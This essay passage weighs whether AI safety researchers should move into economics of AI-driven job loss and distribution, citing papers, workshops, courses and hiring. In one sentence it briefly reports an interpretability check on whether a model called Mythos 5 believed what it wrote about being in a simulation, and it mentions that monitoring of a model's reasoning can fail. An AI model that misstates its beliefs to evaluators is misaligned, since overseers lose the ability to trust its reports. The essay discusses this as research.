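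Chen and colleagues paid $150 an hour, which is a rough price for safety research. At 1,800 hours a year, that comes to $270,000. If an engineer needs two years to learn enough economics to do useful work on distribution, the community gives up $540,000 worth of research before getting anything back. The research could be worth many times that price if it helps to prevent a catastrophe, or very little if agents could have done it. For comparison, Good Ventures, a foundation, gave $165,000 for a Stanford summer course on the economics of transformative AI, so $540,000 would pay for three such courses.

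An interpretability engineer, who studies the activity inside a neural network, would probably give up the most by moving to economics. Anthropic used interpretability methods to investigate whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote about being in a simulation, and got only weak hints that it might not have. Better methods could help when monitoring a model's written reasoning fails. Little of what the engineer knows helps to work out who will bear a tax. Even if AI agents take over most of the engineering, the engineer would do better to look for failures nobody has tested for than to start a degree in public finance.

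A governance researcher who moved to distribution work would also give up valuable work. For example, Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards, and someone could try to turn those conditions into an industry-wide rule. But distribution work also involves drafting rules and consulting officials, so retraining might take months rather than years. Deric Cheng, a governance researcher, has already moved in this direction. In *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, Cheng and Schaal (2026) expect AI's economic effects to arrive in several waves and match different policies to each. They want to move beyond the disagreement between people who see AI as a normal technology and people who expect it to displace most workers.

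A forecaster may have to give up almost no safety work, because an estimate of when AI will be able to do a clerk's job is useful both to a benefits office and to someone planning safety tests. Rewriting the estimate for economists might take two weeks, which would cost $12,000 at the same hourly rate. The cost would be much higher if the forecaster first had to learn enough economics to predict the clerk's wages.

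### Whether safety should include jobs

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that safety researchers should treat the disruption of work as part of their field. They cite evidence that, after ChatGPT appeared, weekly job posts for work such as writing and programming fell 21 per cent relative to posts for more manual jobs. They expect highly skilled workers and owners of capital to get most of the gains, while poorer countries come to depend on foreign AI. They connect this to safety because they worry that people whose labour nobody needs will lose influence over society, even if every AI system follows its instructions.

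If they are right about that, someone who works on distribution is also preventing some of the harm that safety researchers worry about, so a researcher who switches gives up less safety work than it seems. Hazra and colleagues make a similar reply to people who want safety research to cover only catastrophes, arguing that economic damage can accumulate until it causes one. They also describe, but don't answer, the objections that markets will adapt, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, and that technical solutions would work better than labour policy. Even if mass unemployment is a safety problem, that doesn't mean people trained to test language models should be the ones to solve it.

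The recommendations by Hazra and colleagues call for very different skills. Safety researchers could build tools that show which books a company used to train its model, so that authors could claim royalties. Safety researchers would be much less useful for another recommendation, redesigning unemployment insurance.

One recommendation could make AI less safe. Hazra and colleagues want AI researchers to focus on models with open data and open weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), partly to reduce the dominance of a few large companies. But *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for economists who want to enter the field, points out that a developer can no longer supervise or withdraw a model after publishing its weights. Weighing these effects requires both groups. A safety researcher can estimate what a criminal could do with the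 model, and an economist can estimate how much its release would lower prices.

### Recruiting economists for other questions

Joel Becker, the METR researcher who writes as joelbkr, wants economists to move towards safety. In *Economists, mobilize* he asks them to study how soon AI could sharply accelerate AI research, how quickly superintelligence might follow, and what policy should look like given the answers. He doesn't think detailed studies of how people use earlier AI systems are a priority. He says METR and similar groups are in a "frankly insane state of triage", and thinks economists could quickly make leading contributions because so few people are working on these questions. For instance, they could run randomised trials of AI on real technical work, or survey the same workers repeatedly to see how their productivity changes.

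Becker is probably right that economists have the skills. METR used ordinary production functions to estimate how faster coding affects a researcher's total output. Becker's order of priorities is harder to accept if alignment is easy, because someone who no longer fears losing control of AI has less reason to put wages second. Even then, a government would still want to know how long it has to build up a fund. Becker cares about labour questions mainly because they could affect the enormous productive capacity that AI companies may soon hold. Who owns that capacity is also a distribution question, perhaps the most important one.

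*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* covers a broader range of work for economists, including both the concentration of wealth and alignment. It advises them to ask people in governance, policy and technical AI what they need before choosing a project. One of its open problems is alignment research that draws on contract theory. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll showed that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker might do can do best by paying a fixed share of the results, such as a tenth of sales. His proof assumes that the worker can't do severe harm, which isn't a safe assumption about an AI agent. The UK AI Security Institute is therefore looking for a rule that weighs an agent's usefulness against the chance of a catastrophe.

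Some people in the safety community doubt that it is worth building a field of transformative-AI economics now, though they would have been keener five years ago. They say that most economists expected AI to advance more slowly than it has, and that economics training makes people too conventional about it. They prefer short projects that combine economics with other subjects, such as machine learning and political science. In one online discussion, a sceptic gave only about a 20 per cent chance that AI would transform the economy without killing everyone or making everyone rich, which is the outcome in which this field would matter.

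The argument about timing is a good reason not to train new specialists from scratch. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2032, and some forecasters expect AI to do all white-collar work well before then. But an experienced tax economist can comment on a bill next week. The 20 per cent chance that the field matters also rises if alignment is easy, because that rules out most of the futures in which AI kills everyone. If the futures ruled out made up 40 per cent of the total, the chance would become 20 out of 60, or a third. And an economy rich enough to keep everyone in comfort could still leave many people poor if nobody collected the taxes to support them.

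The preference for mixed teams is easier to defend, because political scientists and historians have at least as much to contribute as economists on whether citizens keep any power over a state that no longer needs their labour.

### What joint projects have produced

The Windfall Trust tries to prepare governments for AI's economic effects, mainly by bringing together people from different fields. Its founder, Adrian Brown, previously worked for two decades between government and technology, according to *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS. At a workshop in Washington in 2026, the Trust gave more than 40 people from economics, technology and public policy a scenario set in 2030, in which growth has nearly doubled but underemployment has risen from 8 to 14 per cent. The Trust's *Brief #13* reports that policymakers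 expected more unrest and lower fertility, and thought that retraining wouldn't be enough.

This is a mild scenario by the safety community's standards. If growth starts at 2 per cent, nearly doubling it leaves it below 4 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in Korinek and Suh's AGI cases. A safety forecaster could have added a harsher version in a few days without changing careers.

In July the Trust held a second Washington workshop with Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with other groups. This one did include a faster scenario. In the slow scenario, people work fewer hours than they would like or have unstable earnings. In the fast scenario, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. The 46 participants looked for policies worth starting in 2026 in either case. In the American discussions, support was stronger for taxing capital gains and company profits,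 extending collective bargaining and providing public services that don't depend on having a job. Some participants objected to the government owning stakes in AI companies, and many feared that their ideas were too small for the fast scenario, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*.

About a third of the participants came from industry, including frontier developers, and most of the others came from unions and civil society. Safety researchers could supply scenarios for this kind of workshop, but the scenarios used here drew partly on modelling of AI capabilities by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation better known for its economics.

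The speakers at a workshop in Zurich divided the work much as trade theory would suggest, according to an account by RegHorizon, a policy group. Daniel Naeff explained what AI can do and where it is heading. He works at the AI centre of ETH, a Swiss technical university, so the AI expertise again came from outside the safety organisations. Michael Siegenthaler, also of ETH, presented early signs from the Swiss labour market, and Danny Buerkli of the Windfall Trust explained what was at stake.

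Other projects rely more directly on the safety community. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the grant-funded Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, AI experts and superforecasters about 2030. The organisers described possible rates of AI progress and the economists forecast growth, employment and inequality, so nobody had to change professions. The economists gave exceptionally rapid progress a 14 per cent chance.

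METR and Epoch AI have gone further by hiring economists. Cunningham works alongside METR's specialists in testing AI, and Trammell's work at Epoch covers both takeoff and the ownership of capital. According to Windfall Trust, Trammell argues that AI improving itself may not lead to explosive growth, because a data centre full of geniuses can't simply do all the work in parallel. Becker wants economists to answer questions like this, and an economist at a safety-minded organisation can work on them while still working on distribution.

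In August 2025, Trammell also gave most of the lectures on the Stanford course that Good Ventures paid for. Zach Mazlish, an economics doctoral student at Oxford, gave some of the others, according to the course page, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The grant came through a programme for reducing catastrophic risks, so safety funders were paying economists to teach mostly graduate students. Economists have also funded some of this work themselves, as when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab paid for the *ETAI White Paper*, for which Trammell was a research assistant. His name comes up so often that the field seems to depend heavily on a few people, which strengthens the case for recruiting more.

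BlueDot's *Economics of TAI Fast-Track* is a five-day introduction for economists, with 20 places in each round. They learn how AI works, study possible economic futures and meet others who want to enter the field. Five days may be enough to change the assumptions they start from, though not to give them the fluency that Collins acquired among physicists. An engineer couldn't learn to design a tax in that time, so it is usually much quicker to teach economists about AI.

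Governments and AI companies are also hiring economists for this work. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) of Google DeepMind assess eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare and power, their feasibility and how well they would work across different AI scenarios. Britain has set up an AI Economics Institute under Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics. More than thirty firms have agreed to share data with it on AI in the workplace, and it planned a working group with Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

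Safety funders therefore don't have to build the whole field. They could concentrate on economists who don't work for a government or a developer, and pay them to work with a group such as METR that can get access to a developer's records.
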